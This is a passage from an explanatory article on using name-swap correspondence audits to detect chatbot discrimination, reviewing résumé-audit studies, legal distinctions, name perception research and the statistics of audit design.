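# Correspondence audits and chatbots: can swapping names detect discrimination when no one records who the user is?

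## Unequal treatment, unequal outcomes and the missing record of group

Researchers who study chatbot discrimination ask whether a chatbot answers people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait, and whether some groups get worse answers than others. Suppose two nurses, each with six years' experience and a job offer from the same Denver hospital, send a chatbot the same question about what salary to ask for. It tells one $92,000 and the other $86,000. The company that runs the chatbot has not recorded either user's race or sex, so nobody can sort its logs by group and compare the average salaries it suggests.

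Researchers have two ways to work around the missing record. Economists and sociologists run correspondence audits, in which they send employers or landlords matched written applications under different names and compare the replies. The chatbot version is a name swap, in which the auditor runs the same prompt several times and changes only the user's name. Analysts who hold a lender's or a platform's records instead estimate each person's probable group from a proxy (recorded information such as surname and address) and then compare the groups' average outcomes. The two methods measure different things, and the difference goes back to a distinction in US law.

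### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when an employer throws out applications from women. Disparate impact means that a rule or practice that does not mention group leaves one group worse off. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The rule applied to everyone but excluded Black workers far more often than white ones. The Supreme Court held that such a rule violates Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 unless the employer can show a business need for it.

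Both can happen in the salary case. It is disparate treatment if the chatbot suggests a lower figure because the user's name is Maria rather than Mark, though in court such a claim also depends on intent, a test that is awkward to apply to software. Disparate impact can arise even if the chatbot ignores names and adds ten percent to each user's current pay. If the women who write in earn less than the men, they get lower figures, even though a man on the same pay would get the same advice.

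Economists classify discrimination by its motive. Taste-based discrimination comes from dislike. For example, a restaurant owner who does not want to work beside immigrants hires a weaker native-born cook and bears the cost. Statistical discrimination, a theory that Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, does not require dislike. The employer has imperfect information about each applicant, so he also relies on what he believes about the applicant's group. Suppose two applicants both score 80 on a test where half the variation in scores reflects ability and half is noise, and the employer believes that their groups average 70 and 60. His best guess for each applicant is midway between the score and the group average, which is 75 for the first and 70 for the second, so he hires the first.

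Statistical discrimination is a form of disparate treatment, since the applicant's group changes the decision. It is easy to confuse with disparate impact because both can arise without ill will. Statistical discrimination is also the more likely explanation for a chatbot's unequal answers. A language model learns from text in which women report lower salaries than men, so a lower figure for Maria might be a fair forecast of what women in her position get. It would still be worse advice for someone who wanted to know what salary to request. A model could also have absorbed contempt for a group from its training text, which would be closer to taste-based discrimination. An auditor cannot tell which of the two is at work just from a difference between Maria's answers and Mark's.

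### What reaches the chatbot

Five letters are enough to describe the case.

| Letter | Meaning | In the salary case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | the user's group | the nurse's race or sex, which no one recorded |
| N | the signal of group, usually a name | "Maria", in the message or in memory |
| C | the other cues to group | dialect, hobbies, facts from earlier chats |
| X | the request | what salary to ask for |
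| Y | the outcome | the dollar figure in the answer |

Part of this notation comes from *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of ChatGPT by its maker. The study describes a chatbot as a random process that takes a name and a prompt and generates a response. The chatbot never receives the user's actual group, so the user's sex can affect the response only through N, C or X. The border between C and X is blurry. For example, a user who asks how to negotiate after maternity leave includes the cue in the request.

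A user's name can reach a chatbot in several ways. The simplest is through a message, such as a pasted résumé or a request for help with a signed email. Some chatbots, such as Inflection's Pi, request every user's first name, according to Eloundou and colleagues. The name can also be stored in a profile. Text in ChatGPT's custom instructions field applies to all of a user's chats, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new customization options are exactly what I've been waiting for* describes another field, introduced in January 2025, for what ChatGPT should call the user.

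The last route is memory, which carries details from one conversation into later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a larger preliminary analysis of 12,112 memories from 766 users, found names in 14.6% of them, though some of those names belonged to relatives and other third parties.

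A stored name is one that the chatbot keeps in memory or settings and can see when it answers. Eloundou and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of that user's chats. The share is probably higher now. When that study appeared, memory was a list of saved notes. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has also drawn on past chats in the background, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a 2026 redesign built on that process. ChatGPT may now also use the account name when the setting for referring to past chats is on, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It may therefore see the name of a user who has never typed one into a chat.

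Y can vary even when N, C and X are all fixed. A language model produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random, so the same prompt can give $92,000 on one run and $86,000 on the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that answers can still vary when the model's "temperature" is set to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token and should in theory remove the randomness. The main cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that servers process different users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is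 enough to change the choice between two tokens that are almost tied. Engineers can rewrite the arithmetic so that batch size doesn't affect the result, but an outside auditor can't make a company do so.

Chance alone can therefore look like discrimination. Eloundou and colleagues use a request for project ideas in "ECE", which ChatGPT could read as education or as engineering. If it picked each reading half the time regardless of the user's name, a quarter of female-male pairs would still show education projects going to the woman and engineering projects to the man. In their test, the mix of readings did vary with the name, but the difference vanished when they asked for "some" projects instead of "5".

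The two nurses' answers came from one run each, so they could differ even if the chatbot doesn't discriminate. If a chatbot's figures for a single prompt have a standard deviation of $5,000, an auditor needs roughly a hundred runs per name to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of $2,000.

### Two quantities

One thing a researcher might want to know is the effect of the name: how much the average answer changes when N changes and the other cues and the request stay as they were. The other is the gap: how much the average answer that women actually receive differs from the average answer that men actually receive. In symbols, with a and b for the two groups and E for an average over requests and over repeated runs:

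- effect of the name = E[Y when N is a b-name, C and X fixed] − E[Y when N is an a-name, C and X fixed]
- gap between groups = E[Y among users with A = b] − E[Y among users with A = a]

The gap in outcomes between groups combines the effects of everything that differs between them. Women and men have different names, but they also mention different things, hold different jobs and ask different questions.

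The effect of a name can be smaller or larger than the average gap between the salaries recommended to men and women. Suppose the earlier chatbot, which ignores names and adds ten percent to current pay, is used by men who earn $84,000 on average and women who earn $80,000. The name has no effect, but the average gap is $4,400. Now suppose another chatbot subtracts $2,000 whenever a woman's name appears, but names appear in only 15% of chats. The effect of the name is $2,000 in those chats, but it adds only $300 to the average gap. An auditor who reported zero for the first chatbot would have measured the effect of the name correctly, but a reader who took that to mean that women and men get equal salary advice would be wrong.

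### Three meanings of "inferred"

With A missing, every study has to get group from somewhere, and writers use the phrase "inferred demographics" for three quite different procedures.

A chatbot may infer the user's group itself, either explicitly or just by tending to answer as though the user belonged to it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested this with pairs of five-turn conversations that ended in the same request for five movies. One version contained cues that people associate with a group, such as foods, hobbies or cultural references, and the other had neutral filler. Neither named the group. Across five open models, cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations every time, while cues associated with white users never produced a significant shift. Larger shifts went with larger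 changes inside the model, and subtracting that internal pattern while the model wrote could suppress the shift, though how selectively this worked depended on the model and the trait. The study shows that an unstated inference can change an answer, but it tested only small models on movie recommendations, so it doesn't measure the effect on salary advice from a large commercial chatbot. Models may also infer a user's group without a longer conversation. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of whether models infer who is asking from the question alone, found such inferences at similar average rates across six subject areas, with large differences between models.

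An analyst may instead estimate a user's group afterwards from records, without using the chatbot. The estimate is a probability, such as 0.7 that a user is Black given her surname and neighborhood.

An auditor may instead assign the group by choosing a name, without inferring anything about a real user. She labels a prompt "Black woman" because it contains a name that she expects a reader to associate with Black women.

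All three can differ for the same person. Suppose Jordan Washington, an invented user, is a Black woman who writes back-end software and lives in a mostly white suburb. She asks the chatbot about salary in brisk technical prose, and it answers as it would answer a man. Her surname suggests to the analyst that she is Black, but her address suggests that she is white, so he estimates a middling probability that she is Black. The auditor replays her question once as Emily and once as Lakisha, without claiming that either name describes Jordan. The chatbot had the conversation but perhaps not the address, while the analyst had the address but not the conversation. The auditor didn't need either to choose the names.

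Such misreadings are common when a model guesses from real chats. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had reported their age, gender and country. They removed the messages in which users stated such facts and asked an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to guess them from the rest. The model did well on country and fairly well on gender overall, but it mistook half of the women for men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, and never correctly identified a user as 45 or over. Its explanations relied on stereotypes, such as that technical content comes from men. Newer models may guess better. The researchers also asked the model directly for a guess, which differs from asking a chatbot a question about pay.

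These errors affect the two quantities differently. A chatbot that discriminates acts on its guess about a user's group, whereas the gap is between the groups users actually belong to. Suppose a chatbot gives a figure $4,000 lower to everyone it takes for a woman, but recognizes only half of the women and mistakes no men for women. All else equal, the average gap between women and men is then $2,000. A name swap could show a difference closer to $4,000, provided the chatbot associates the names with the genders the auditor intended.

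## How a correspondence audit works

The first correspondence audits went out by post in Britain in 1969, and they replaced an earlier kind of test that used people.

### From actors to letters

In 1967 Political and Economic Planning, a British research institute, sent matched actors of different ethnic origins to ask about the same jobs and homes. *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (Riach and Rich, 2002) describes how such tests usually ran. The testers claimed equivalent schooling and experience, rehearsed their answers together, and filled in a form after each interview. The British researchers always sent the minority tester first, so that a job filled between the two visits could not inflate the measured discrimination.

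The weak point of in-person tests was the match between the testers. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, who examined a series of American tests in 1993, objected that nobody could show that two people were alike in everything an employer might care about. Testers also knew what the study was for, and some may have wanted to find discrimination. The sociologist Robin Ward had said much the same about the British tests in 1969. Political and Economic Planning replied that it hired professionals because a good actor can play a role more convincingly than someone who holds it in real life. In-person tests were also expensive, so researchers used few pairs of testers, and one badly matched pair could largely determine a result.

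Correspondence audits replace the tester with letters. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke answered advertisements for white-collar jobs in four parts of England with matched written applications from people of different national origins. Asian immigrants did significantly worse than British-born applicants. The differences for West Indians and Cypriots were small enough to be due to chance, and Australians did as well as the British. Because two applications to one employer can't be word-for-word copies, researchers write two or more standard letters and alternate them between the groups so that a better letter doesn't favor one group.

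British researchers have repeated such tests ever since. *Racial Discrimination in Britain, 1969–2017*, a review that includes a new experiment from 2016–17, finds modest discrimination against white minorities of European origin throughout that period. Others have applied the design to rental housing and Airbnb hosts.

Researchers long doubted that the method could work for Black Americans. Riach and Rich thought a name could convey sex and many ethnic origins but not that an applicant was African American, and they suggested listing Black political or cultural activities under "Interests" instead. Two years later, an American experiment showed that first names could convey that an applicant was Black.

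### The steps

That experiment was Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), and most later résumé audits follow its basic design. They began with real résumés from two job-search websites, all more than six months old, and removed the names and contact details. They adapted Boston résumés for use in Chicago and vice versa, replacing the schools and employers with local ones. Then they sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool, and widened the difference by adding features such as volunteer work or a certificate to the stronger ones.

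The researchers searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They also asked 30 people per name, in public places in Chicago, to guess the race of someone with that name. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many respondents did not perceive them as distinctively Black names, although the birth records showed that they were. Names can also suggest other things, such as social class, which is a separate problem.

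Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each. At each level, they randomly assigned a Black name to one résumé and a white name to the other. They also chose fonts, layouts and postal addresses at random.

To track replies, the researchers gave each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality its own voicemail number, and matched every message to an application. They counted an invitation to interview by phone or email as a callback. They could not record replies by letter because the applicants' addresses were invented, but personnel managers told them that employers almost never mailed interview invitations.

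The last step is a subtraction. Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with white names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, with n applications in each group, is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

which comes to about 0.8 points here, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.7 to 4.7 points. The formula treats each reply as independent, but the result remained significant when Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed for correlated replies from the same employer. For scale, an extra year of experience raised the callback rate by 0.4 points, so a white name was worth about eight years of experience.

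### What random assignment secures

Chance decided which résumé got which name, so although a particular Lakisha may have had a weaker résumé than the Emily who applied for the same job, such differences even out over thousands of applications. In this experiment, both groups averaged 7.8 years of experience, and 72% of each had a college degree. An analyst who compares real workers in survey data can't rely on differences evening out, because employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record. Real workers also choose where to apply, and Galos and Coppock (2023) consider avoiding that problem the main advantage of the design.

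In the notation of the previous section, the auditor assigns N at random, so N is unrelated to C and X. The difference in average replies is therefore the effect of the name, averaged over the jobs and résumés the auditor happened to choose.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used a paired design, in which each employer receives applications from both groups. In an unpaired design, each employer receives one application, with the name drawn at random. Pairing gives more precise results because some employers call nearly everyone and others call nobody, and comparing applications within each employer cancels those differences. Suppose 1,000 employers each receive a pair of applications. Forty call both applicants, 60 call only the white one, 30 call only the Black one and 870 call neither. The callback rates are 10% and 7%, and the standard error of the three-point difference is 0.94 points. An unpaired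 audit with the same callback rates and 2,000 applications, each to a different employer, would have a standard error of 1.25 points. It would need about 3,500 employers to match the paired audit's precision.

Pairing has drawbacks too. An employer who notices two similar applications may become suspicious, and one applicant may affect another's chances, as when a manager with one interview slot calls whoever looks best. An unpaired audit avoids both problems and can use the same résumé under every name. The interference may be small in practice. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent four applications to each of 9,220 advertisements and found no sign of interference.

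### How the gap varies

An average gap of three points could mean that every employer discriminates a little or that a few discriminate heavily. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent too few résumés to any one company to show which. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) designed the experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* to find out. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 large US companies, with every job at a company in a different county. Each job received up to eight applications, sent in pairs, one with a Black name and one with a white name. Between 2019 and 2021 they sent more than 83,000 applications. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names.

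Applications with white names therefore received about 9% more contacts, compared with 50% more in the 2004 experiment. The gap in percentage points shrank much less, from 3.2 to about 2. Very large companies may discriminate less than others, but much of the difference between 9% and 50% comes from the higher overall contact rate, since a two-point gap is a smaller fraction of 23% than of 6%.

Each company's gap is hard to measure. With fewer than 400 applications per group, chance could give the measured gaps a standard deviation of nearly three points even if every company had the same true gap. After adjusting for this noise, Kline and colleagues estimated that the true gaps had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

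The researchers also asked which individual companies they could name with confidence. Testing 108 companies one by one at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms even if none discriminated. They instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the companies flagged. Holding that rate to 5%, they flagged 23 companies for discriminating against Black applicants, and at least 22 of those should be real cases. The 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. Companies that handled callbacks centrally had much smaller gaps.

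For sex, the average gap was close to zero because some companies favored men and others favored women, and this unequal treatment roughly cancelled out. The standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points, larger than for race. Similarly, Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 US audits with 243,202 applications and found no significant gender gap overall, but the extent of discrimination varied with the type of occupation.

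The racial gap in callbacks also varies by type of job. Braun and colleagues sent their 36,880 applications, all from invented new graduates, in 2016 and 2017. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below white men's for management jobs, but only 1.7 points below for office and administrative support. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found that the gap did not differ significantly between occupations, but they sent an eighth as many applications and covered a narrower range of jobs.

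### Pooling the audits

To combine audits with very different callback rates, researchers usually work with the positive response ratio, which is the minority group's rate of positive replies divided by the majority group's. If y is the number of positive replies and n the number of applications, with T for the minority (treated) group and C for the comparison group,

- ratio = (y_T / n_T) ÷ (y_C / n_C)
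- standard error of its logarithm = √(1/y_T − 1/n_T + 1/y_C − 1/n_C)

The ratio for Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment is 0.67, with a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.81. A standard pooled analysis weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, so an estimate with half the standard error counts four times as much.

*The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) pooled 283 hiring audits with about 1.4 million applications. Before any correction for publication bias, applicants with Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds received about 41% fewer positive replies than majority applicants. Small studies are more likely to be published when they find an effect, which inflates a simple average, and many of the estimates shrank once Lippens adjusted for this. The penalty for Asian applicants fell to 7% after a further adjustment for differences in study design,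 with an interval that just includes zero. Lippens also found that discrimination against ethnic minorities in Western Europe rises with unemployment, when employers can be choosier, but found no such pattern in North America.

*Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large analysis, compares discrimination in hiring and rental housing across 2,928 estimates. Racial and ethnic discrimination is stronger in hiring, where the response ratio for minority applicants is roughly 15% lower than in housing, or about 7% lower after correcting for publication bias. Poor or working-class applicants fare worse with landlords than with employers. Devos and colleagues suggest that landlords use class to judge who will pay the rent. The pooled evidence leaves little doubt that names change replies, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the group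 and the market, so a figure from hiring is a poor guide to the effect elsewhere.

### Equal averages, unequal spreads

Written applications solved the problem of mismatched testers, but they are still open to another of Heckman and Siegelman's objections. An audit equalizes what is on the page, but employers also care about qualities that are not on it, such as reliability. Even if these qualities have the same average in two groups, they may vary more in one, and this alone can produce different callback rates.

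Suppose quality is normally distributed with the same mean in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. An employer calls everyone whose quality is above a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Called, standard deviation 1 | Called, standard deviation 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unit above the mean | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| One unit below the mean | 84.1% | 74.8% |

The more varied group has more exceptional applicants and more very weak ones, so more of its members pass a high cut-off and more fail a low one. This happens even though the employer isn't hostile to either group and doesn't think either is better on average.

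An employer who sees only a résumé cannot observe hidden quality, but he can estimate an applicant's chance of clearing the high cut-off. If he calls anyone whose chance is at least one in five, he calls everyone in the second group and no one in the first, even though the résumés are identical. The auditor also influences the result by choosing how strong the résumés are, and therefore how far above or below the cut-off they fall. She might find discrimination against one group with weak résumés and against the other with strong ones.

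Riach and Rich complained that Heckman and Siegelman never named a hidden quality that could explain the actual findings, such as why women faced discrimination when they applied for jobs as computer analyst programmers but not as computer programmers. They judged the objection "not proven", borrowing the Scottish verdict. The objection also leaves the basic finding intact, since the name still changed the reply. Kline and colleagues point out that an employer who is influenced by an applicant's perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, whatever the reason. The objection does cast doubt on the explanation of a gap, and on the assumption that the gap would be the same for stronger or weaker résumés.

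David Neumark proposed a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012). It requires résumés that vary in quality as well as in name. In simplified form, the model is

- white callback rate = Φ[(q − c) / σ_W]
- Black callback rate = Φ[(q − d − c) / σ_B]

Here q is the value of the credentials on the page, c is the cut-off, σ is the spread of hidden quality in each group, and d is the penalty that employers attach to being Black. Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A better credential raises q by the same amount for everyone, but it changes the callback rate less in a group with a larger spread. The researcher can compare how strongly the two groups' callbacks respond to credentials, use that to work out the ratio of the spreads, and then solve for d.

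Bertrand and Mullainathan's figures illustrate the calculation. When they ranked résumés by predicted appeal, the callback rate rose from 7.18% for the weaker half to 13.60% for the stronger half among white names, and from 5.37% to 8.60% among Black names. Better credentials moved white applicants 0.36 standard deviations closer to the cut-off and Black applicants 0.24. If the credentials were worth the same to both groups, the spread would have to be about 1.5 times as large for Black applicants. Since the cut-off was high, a larger spread would have helped Black applicants, so the raw gap would understate the penalty. But each of the four rates comes from only about 800 résumés, too few to rule out equal spreads.

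The correction assumes that hidden quality follows a normal distribution, or at least a known one. It also assumes that employers value a given credential equally in both groups. This is harder to defend, because employers may skim Black applicants' résumés and miss the credential, or see it and discount it. The weaker response would then itself be discrimination, but Neumark's method would count it as a larger spread in hidden quality.

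Braun and colleagues build a model on the related idea that employers judge minority applicants less accurately when they rely on subjective impressions. As in the earlier example of the two test scores, an employer with a noisy impression moves his estimate toward the group average. Suppose quality has the same average and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the noise in his impressions has a variance of 1 for majority applicants and 2 for minority applicants. His estimates then have a standard deviation of 0.71 for majority applicants and 0.58 for minority applicants. If he calls applicants whose estimated quality is at least one unit above the average, he calls 7.9% of the majority and 4.2% of the minority.

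According to the model, credentials an employer can verify should help close the gap, but only where hiring relies on such criteria. Braun and colleagues tested this by randomly adding credentials to résumés. In jobs with little room for subjective judgment, a sales internship narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7. The original gap in these jobs was only about two points, so either credential would have closed it, although the estimates are imprecise. In jobs that depend on judgment, the same credentials did not narrow the gap. Because the type of job was not randomly assigned, some other difference between the jobs could explain the contrast.

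### What callbacks leave out

Correspondence audits measure only callbacks, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could not translate their gap into a difference in job offers or pay. Kline and colleagues warn that an audit may also miss bias that appears only later in the hiring process. Some of the older in-person tests followed applicants through to an offer, which is impossible by letter. Audits also don't cover jobs that people find through friends and relatives.

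An audit also removes the applicant's own choices by sending both groups to the same jobs in equal numbers. Real job seekers may avoid employers they expect to reject them. If Black applicants can tell which companies discriminate and avoid them, they will face less discrimination than the audit's average suggests, but they will also give up jobs there. Braun and colleagues report that among mid-career graduates, Black men are 9.5 percentage points less likely than white men to work in the occupations that depend most on subjective judgment, and 7.7 points less likely among those who studied the same fields as the invented applicants. Employers' decisions and workers' choices could both add to that gap, and the callback experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

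Finally, an audit can establish discrimination on average without establishing it in any one decision. Of the 1,323 advertisements that Bertrand and Mullainathan answered, 111 produced more callbacks for white names and 46 produced more for Black names. Some of the 46 employers may have preferred Black applicants, but luck and small differences between résumés could explain many of these cases. They could also explain a similar number of the 111, and nobody can tell which ones. An auditor can run a chatbot prompt a hundred times under each name, but she can't repeat an employer's decision to see whether it would be the same. Even with eight applications per job, Kline and colleagues could conclude only that at least 7% of the jobs in their experiment involved discrimination against Black names.

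US courts have let testers sue more readily over housing than over hiring. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a company had told a Black tester that it had no apartments available while telling a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she never intended to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives every person a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester had been told the truth, so he could not sue on that ground. In employment, a federal appeals court allowed testers to sue in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), but Kline and colleagues say it is unresolved whether testing organizations can sue. The applicants in a correspondence audit are fictitious, so no rejected person can bring the claim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, can open a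 case itself through a commissioner's charge, which it did about 13 times a year between 2016 and 2019.

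## What changes when only the name changes

A résumé audit changes only the name, but a name can affect several of an employer's beliefs about the applicant. An employer who sees the name Lakisha Washington may conclude that the applicant is Black. He may also guess that she grew up poor, or he may not think about her race or class at all. The callback rate measures only what employers did. To interpret it, an auditor needs to know what people infer from the names and has to decide which of those inferences count as part of race.

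### How people read names

Most auditors have not tested how people perceive the names they use. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 correspondence audits since 1970 that used names to signal race. More than a third reused Bertrand and Mullainathan's names or a list from a popular economics book, and fewer than one in five tested perceptions of the names.

Gaddis then ran his own test with 200 first names from New York birth records for 1994 to 2012. He showed 20 of them to each of 7,881 American online workers, who typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each name, or "none". He randomized whether each respondent saw the first names alone or with surnames, and which kind of surname. The table gives the share of answers that matched the race Gaddis meant the first name to signal.

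| First name | No surname | Black surname | White surname |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 75.0% | 82.5% | 66.5% |
| White | 87.3% | 67.9% | 92.4% |

Individual names differed much more than these averages. With a Black surname, over 95% of respondents read DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but fewer than 65% read Bria, Sade or Lyric that way. Much of the variation was related to class. Respondents recognized the Black names that the least educated mothers favored 91.8% of the time, but those that the most educated mothers favored only 59.5%. White names showed a weaker pattern in the opposite direction. Black respondents recognized Black names somewhat more often than white respondents did, and Asian respondents recognized them least often.

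Surnames are a poor substitute for first names in signaling that someone is Black. Only nine of the 1,000 most common American surnames belong mostly to Black people, and two-thirds of respondents still read a white first name as white when a Black surname followed it. Gaddis suggests this might explain why three audits of for-profit college credentials disagreed about racial discrimination, even though different teams ran them at about the same time in many of the same cities. The team that found no discrimination used Black surnames with generic or white first names, but the audits also differed in other ways. Hispanic surnames work much better, since only 17.8% of respondents read a white first name as white when a Hispanic surname followed it.

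Misreading shrinks the gap that an audit measures. Let p be the share of readers who take the Black name to belong to a Black person, q the share who think the same of the white name, and δ the average penalty for seeming Black among readers whose perception the name changes. If the name matters only through perceived race, and nobody reads the two names the wrong way round, then

- measured gap = (p − q) × δ

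Suppose the penalty is four percentage points and nobody takes the white name for a Black person's. An audit would find a gap of 3.7 points with a name that 92% of readers recognize as a Black person's, but only 2.4 points with one that 60% recognize. An auditor who used Bria might miss discrimination that they would have found with Tanisha.

Gaddis's respondents were people. A language model may have different associations with the same names, so a chatbot auditor can't assume a list of names that works on employers will also work on the model.

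### Who has a distinctive name

Black and white Americans chose from much the same first names until the late 1960s. Fryer and Levitt (2004), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, found that this changed abruptly in the early 1970s. Most Black parents, particularly in racially isolated neighborhoods, chose increasingly distinctive names, while a smaller group moved toward names that white parents also used. Fryer and Levitt think the best explanation is that the Black Power movement changed how Black Americans saw their identity. Marginal Revolution's *If Shemekia were Sally would she earn more?* (2003) quotes their finding that more than 40% of Black girls born in California in recent years received a name that no white girl born there in the same year received.

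According to VoxEU, distinctive names at first correlated only weakly with socioeconomic status, but the correlation rose dramatically during the 1970s. A distinctive name may therefore be a weaker sign of class on an older applicant's résumé than on a younger one's.

Fryer and Levitt also found that, after accounting for circumstances at birth, Black people with distinctive names did no worse in later life than other Black people. They argued in the 2003 working-paper version that this is compatible with the résumé audits, although the findings seem to conflict. Perhaps a Black woman called Emily gets interviews that one called Lakisha doesn't, but loses the advantage when the employer meets her. An audit uses the name to reveal race, so it estimates how much revealing race hurts an applicant at that stage. Fryer and Levitt estimated how much a distinctive name hurts someone whose race most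 employers will learn anyway.

Many Black Americans don't have a distinctively Black name. In the New York records, only 18.9% of Black children had a name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. That figure is hard to reconcile with the one from California, which covers only girls and may include many names given to just one child. But most of the names that New York's Black mothers chose most often, such as Anthony, Ashley, Joshua and Kayla, were also common among white children. A chatbot that penalizes users called Lakisha would not penalize a Black user called Ashley for her race unless it picked up some other cue. An audit that uses highly distinctive names may correctly measure how users with those names are treated, but applying the result to all Black users would overstate the harm.

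### When a name changes more than one belief

Ideally, a name would change the reader's belief about group and leave every other relevant belief alone. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call this condition information equivalence. If B stands for a reader's beliefs about everything relevant except group, the condition is that, for every reader,

- B when the name is Black = B when the name is white

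If it fails, the measured difference may not match the effect of the belief about group in size or even in sign.

Dafoe and colleagues expect that, by default, changing one detail also changes what readers believe about other details, because a sensible reader uses a new fact to revise his beliefs about anything that usually goes with it. They showed this by giving 3,080 Americans a story about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The first group also tended to think it richer, whiter, more Christian and more likely to be an American ally. The researchers call this kind of check a placebo test, in which they ask about things that the manipulation should leave unchanged and see whether the answers differ.

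They also ran placebo tests on names, using an earlier experiment in which Americans judged welfare applicants called Emily or Latoya. Respondents' beliefs about the two women differed on more than race. Adding an assessment of each applicant as a worker brought beliefs about things like work experience and criminal convictions closer together, but beliefs still differed about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child. The samples were small (156 people without the assessment and 312 with it), but the much larger study of democracy showed a similar pattern, in which stating a fact mainly evens out beliefs about that fact and closely related ones.

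The New York birth records show how a pair of names can differ in both race and class. Suppose an auditor compares Jake, a white name that educated mothers favor, with DaQuan. About 92% of boys called DaQuan have Black mothers, but only 13% of the mothers who chose the name had any college education. Because the pair differs in class as well as race, it fails the test of information equivalence. The auditor could replace DaQuan with Jabari. The share of Jabaris with Black mothers is just as high, but 57% of the mothers who chose that name had some college education.

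Suppose employers call back 10% of Jakes, 7.6% of Jabaris and 6.2% of DaQuans. Race could explain the 2.4-point gap between Jake and Jabari, and class the further 1.4 points between Jabari and DaQuan. Employers who ignored class could also produce these rates, if seeming Black lowers the callback rate by four points and 60% of employers read Jabari as Black while 95% read DaQuan that way. The auditor can't tell the two explanations apart until she has measured both the race and the class that readers associate with each name.

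Bertrand and Mullainathan reported little evidence that employers had inferred class from their names, but that evidence covers only the names they used. Crabtree and colleagues have since studied perceptions of class alongside race, and in 2023 Crabtree, Gaddis and others published ratings of 600 names for perceived race, income, education and citizenship. An auditor can use such ratings to find names that readers associate with different races but similar incomes. But she can't use them to match names on traits nobody rated, such as perceived age or religion.

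Dafoe and colleagues had the most success with stories in which chance decided the fact of interest. In one version of the nuclear story, an assassin's bullet either killed a president, which led to a military coup, or only wounded him. Readers had little reason to think that a country whose president survived had been richer or more Christian to begin with. This method doesn't work for names, since it is hard to imagine a believable story in which chance assigns someone's race.

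### Why an audit needs many names

Names within a group differ in how clearly they suggest race, what they imply about class and age, and who they remind the reader of. A single pair of names therefore can't represent two groups, however many times the auditor uses it.

Suppose the true average answer varies between names in the same group with a standard deviation of τ, and repeated answers under one name vary with a standard deviation of σ. If the auditor uses k randomly chosen names and collects n answers in total for each group, the standard error of the difference between groups is

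- √(2τ²/k + 2σ²/n)

Collecting more answers reduces only the term that contains n. In the salary case, suppose τ is $1,000 and σ is $5,000. An auditor who runs the prompt 10,000 times as Emily and 10,000 times as Lakisha has a standard error of about $1,400 for the difference between groups. If she spreads the same number of runs over 50 names per group, the standard error falls to about $210.

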